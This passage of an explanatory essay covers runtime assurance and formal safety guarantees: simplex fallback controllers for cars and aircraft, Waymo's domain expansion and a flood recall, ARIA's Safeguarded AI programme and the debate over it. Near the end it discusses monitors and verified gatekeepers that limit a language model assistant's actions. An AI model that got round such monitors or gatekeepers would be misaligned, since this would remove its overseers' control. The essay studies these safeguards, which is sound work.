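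The two controllers could switch back and forth forever without the car making progress. Eberhart and colleagues prevent this by limiting the number of switches or by using timers. In simulations, they used a prototype planner from Mazda as the main controller, the pull-over rule as the first fallback and the following-distance rule as the second. In one run, the car was speeding up to merge when a vehicle in the next lane braked for half a second. The second fallback took over and braked, then the first resumed control, and the car merged as planned. When the other vehicle braked for two seconds, the car merged farther back instead. No collisions occurred in any of the simulations.

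Developers can reduce the advance proof even further. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) contrasts designers who verify the backup controller heavily with others who make no assumptions about it. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) takes the second approach. The backup controller proposes a sequence of commands to bring the system to safety, and the decision module checks it before letting the main controller act. If the check fails, the system follows the last sequence that passed. Mehmood and colleagues proved that the architecture is safe and applied it to groups of robots and of F-16 aircraft. Neural networks prevented collisions between the aircraft, although they occasionally issued unsafe commands.

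### When the fallback is unsafe in the new domain

An ordinary simplex system cannot have a wider domain than its fallback. If the car's decision module still uses the dry-road figures in the rain, it leaves the network in control until the gap is about 27.5 metres. The fallback then brakes as hard as it can, and the car hits the obstacle at about 13 m/s. The developer therefore has to extend the fallback first. This is usually much easier than extending the network's guarantee, because a braking controller has few variables and its proof can leave the braking rate as a symbol.

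A second fallback with weaker assumptions can help, but only if the car is always in a state from which that fallback works. Suppose it is meant for icy roads, where the car can brake at only 1 m/s². Stopping from 20 m/s then takes 200 metres, so the car would always have to keep that gap at that speed, even on dry roads. In the black-box version, an unsuitable fallback is less dangerous because the decision module rejects its unsafe plans. But the module predicts the effects of those plans with a model of the road, and if that model still describes dry asphalt, the module will approve plans that fail in the rain.

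In some situations the usual response is wrong. An empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit on 20 April 2026, according to a recall report from the US road safety regulator, NHTSA (2026). It detected water that it might be unable to cross, slowed down and drove on. Slowing down is reasonable for a puddle, but this water was impassable. Waymo stopped operating that same day at times and places with an elevated risk of such floods. The Next Web's *Waymo recalls 3,791 robotaxis after a vehicle drove into a flooded road* (2026) reported that engineers were still working on a permanent software fix three weeks later. A verified service could also restrict its domain within a day, because narrowing a domain requires no new proof.

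### How robotaxi services expand

Waymo's *Safe, Routine, Ready* (2025), published when the company began driverless operation in Miami and announced four more cities, describes the process Waymo repeats in each city. The company compares its cars' driving with a proven baseline, looks for local peculiarities, refines the software where necessary, and validates the result on the road and in simulation. The driving software and the procedures for running a fleet carry over, and Waymo says that each new city requires fewer adjustments. Future Transport News' *Waymo details criteria for safe deployment of autonomous vehicles* reports that the company also reviews its readiness before introducing a new vehicle type or a major software upgrade. Waymo releases changes gradually, and its *From the road* (2026) announced that driverless rides in four further cities would at first be limited to employees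 and that a new vehicle type was driving with a specialist on board.

Waymo's evidence is statistical because the company is estimating a risk. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) describes Waymo's readiness review as an assessment of the risk that remains in a new deployment, and Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) explains that the company uses twelve criteria together to judge whether that risk is acceptably low. After 270 million autonomous miles, Waymo (2026) reported 93% fewer injury-causing crashes involving pedestrians. How far this figure applies to a new city depends on how similar the city is to the old ones. A million miles in the new city without a serious crash would alone rule out only serious-crash rates above about three per million miles, so most of the evidence has to come from elsewhere. Unlike a proof, statistics also cover causes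 of crashes that nobody thought of, if they occurred often enough in the data.

### The case for AI with proved guarantees

Dalrymple and colleagues want developers of powerful AI to go beyond such evidence and provide guarantees proved relative to a world model. Nora Ammann defends the proposal in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. She points out that society already demands high safety standards for aircraft, nuclear power plants and medical devices, and that a proof lets regulators or competitors check a company's claim without trusting the company. She adds that developers can use the same world model and specification for successive AI systems, which spreads the work of building them. Such reuse helps less when the domain widens, because the world model then has to change.

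The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is spending £59 million on these ideas in a programme that runs from 2024 to 2027. The programme originally aimed to show that AI can control physical systems, such as electricity grids, under mathematical guarantees. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained that it had cancelled a funding round for specialised AI because general AI models were improving so fast that they would probably soon have the required abilities anyway. In *Safeguarded AI* (2026), the current director, Ammann, sets out a revised plan that moves £18 million into tools that let large numbers of AI agents produce verified software and models. Ammann also thinks an international agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind verified "gatekeepers" has become less likely.

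According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the programme now funds eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million and has dropped a planned second call for projects on physical systems. The earlier projects on physical systems will run to their scheduled end, and Ammann still hopes to reach applications that include a main controller with a monitor and a backup. But for now the programme will produce less evidence about widening a physical domain than it would have under its original plan.

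One planned tool that could make release steps easier is a database that accepts a theorem only with a valid proof and does not recheck everything when somebody adds a fact. Widening the domain is harder than adding a fact, because it replaces an assumption that existing theorems may depend on. The database could still help find those theorems if it stores each theorem's dependencies.

### Objections and replies

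Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), objects that proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to the physical world. Engineers verified the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but one analysis attributes only about 20% of the risk of such missions to software. Self-driving cars also have no proof that they will not crash. Ammann replies that a model can be correct without being exact. It may state only that a temperature stays below 50 degrees, for example. A monitor can then switch to a safer controller if reality departs from the model. This answers the claim that useful guarantees need a precise simulation of the world, but the guarantee still depends on evidence that the temperature stays below 50 degrees.

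Dickson also thinks the proposals promise a failure rate of zero. Martinez Suñe, now the ARIA programme's science and technology lead, replies that the specification can itself contain probabilities, so a guarantee may limit the risk of harm without ruling it out. A related objection is that guarantees would cover only short periods. Ammann responds by pointing to the black-box simplex architecture, which only has to establish at each moment that the system can still be rescued a few steps later. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approving an AI system for a fixed period, after which it shuts down or enters a safe mode unless a new verification succeeds.

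The dispute is sharper over biology. Dickson argues that predicting whether a new virus is harmful would require simulating a human body for years, while in 2022 researchers could simulate one very simple cell for 20 minutes. Ammann proposes asking only whether any of the virus's proteins could help it enter a human cell. A system that blocked every sequence for such a protein would also block some useful gene therapies, so it would be overly cautious, like a car that keeps wet-road gaps on dry roads. Ammann acknowledges that current methods cannot answer even this narrower question.

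In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who developed a widely used software-testing tool, argues that even small language models are far too large to verify. The simplex architecture avoids this difficulty because it needs no proof about the network. His other objection, which is harder to answer, is that a world model only moves the problem, since somebody must still show that it matches reality, and that the effort might be better spent on studying the threats directly. Ammann replies that every approach to AI safety makes assumptions about the world, and that in this one they are at least written down where others can examine them. This is an advantage for domain extension, because the developer can use the written assumptions to decide what to measure in the new city.

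Even with a guarantee, runtime monitoring is useful if the guarantee has assumptions left to check. A reader commenting under *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, however, called monitoring an excellent idea but pointless for anyone who truly has a guarantee.

Dickson expected AI to provide major help only once it was superintelligent, which would be too late. Part of this prediction is already out of date, because AI now writes machine-checked proofs for widely used software. But Dickson had conceded that AI would help with proving, and thought modelling and specification were harder. Ammann expects AI to help people with those too, by suggesting parts of a model and searching for counterexamples to a specification.

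In the last objection, Dickson asks how anyone knows that the machine in front of them is the one in the proof. Ammann suggests cryptographic authentication and tamper-resistant hardware. A service that updates its software regularly would need to link every release to its proof, or it could run a new network with the old network's certificate.

### What a step would mean for a language model

Extending a car's domain to wet roads means changing the limits on a few measurable quantities. There is no agreed list of such quantities for a general-purpose language model. A developer can limit the length or language of a text, but these limits have little to do with whether an answer does harm. Dickson gives the example of misinformation, where the developer can't know whether somebody will post an answer online, put it in a speech or email it to a stranger, and where even a true statement can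 mislead out of context. Ammann agrees that chatbots are a poor fit for the approach, because natural language is too open a domain for anyone to specify safety formally.

| | Narrow controller | AI-written software with a proof | General-purpose language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating domain | Ranges of a few physical quantities | The inputs that a program accepts | Any text, and whatever readers do with the answer |
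| Example of a step | Add wet roads | Accept messages of 128 bytes instead of 64 | Add medical questions |
| Evidence needed about the world | Brake and sensor tests in rain | That the hardware and compiler behave as modelled | No agreed measure |
| Fallback | Brake | Reject the input | Decline to answer, which can itself do harm |

Even the boundary of the step is unclear for the language model, since a question about poor sleep may or may not be medical. A monitor could compare numerical features of each text with stored ranges, as the vehicle experiment's monitor did with images, but a text inside the old ranges could still be a dangerous request. A conservative world model would also have to cover how people react to what they read. In a comment on the Alignment Forum under *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a reader asks how anybody could produce one that covers human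 psychology.

A guarantee is more feasible if it covers what a language model can do instead of what it writes. Suppose a language model assistant can act only through a small verified program, which allows payments of up to £100 to approved accounts. The language model is then the unverified main controller. Raising the limit to £200 is a well-defined step, and the developer may only have to change one number in the proof. The guarantee does not rule out bad advice about which bills to pay.

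Adding a new ability is a larger step than raising a limit. An assistant that can read confidential files but cannot send messages cannot leak their contents by message, and neither can one that can send messages but never sees the files, but an assistant with both abilities can. The proofs for the first two assistants do not combine to cover the third, for the same reason that proofs for dry and wet roads do not cover a drive that includes both. The developer needs an invariant for the combined system, such as that no message contains data from a confidential file. To enforce it, the verified program would have to track where the data came from, because it cannot rely on the language model to do so.

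AI-written software with proofs is easier to extend than either kind of AI controller, because its operating domain consists mostly of precisely defined inputs. Most of the effort in each step is therefore specification and proof, and AI can repeat much of the proof work at each release. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes research on turning part of what an AI system has learned into verified code. As an example of the limits, it notes that a physicist can usually write down an algorithm for steering a rocket, but not the one their own brain uses to recognise their mother. Hatfield-Dodds likewise expects that machine learning will keep outperforming explicit software at some tasks. If a rocket steered with verified code but found its landing site with a neural network, engineers could extend the steering to stronger winds by proof. For landing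 in fog, they would still need test flights, a monitor and a safe way to abort.
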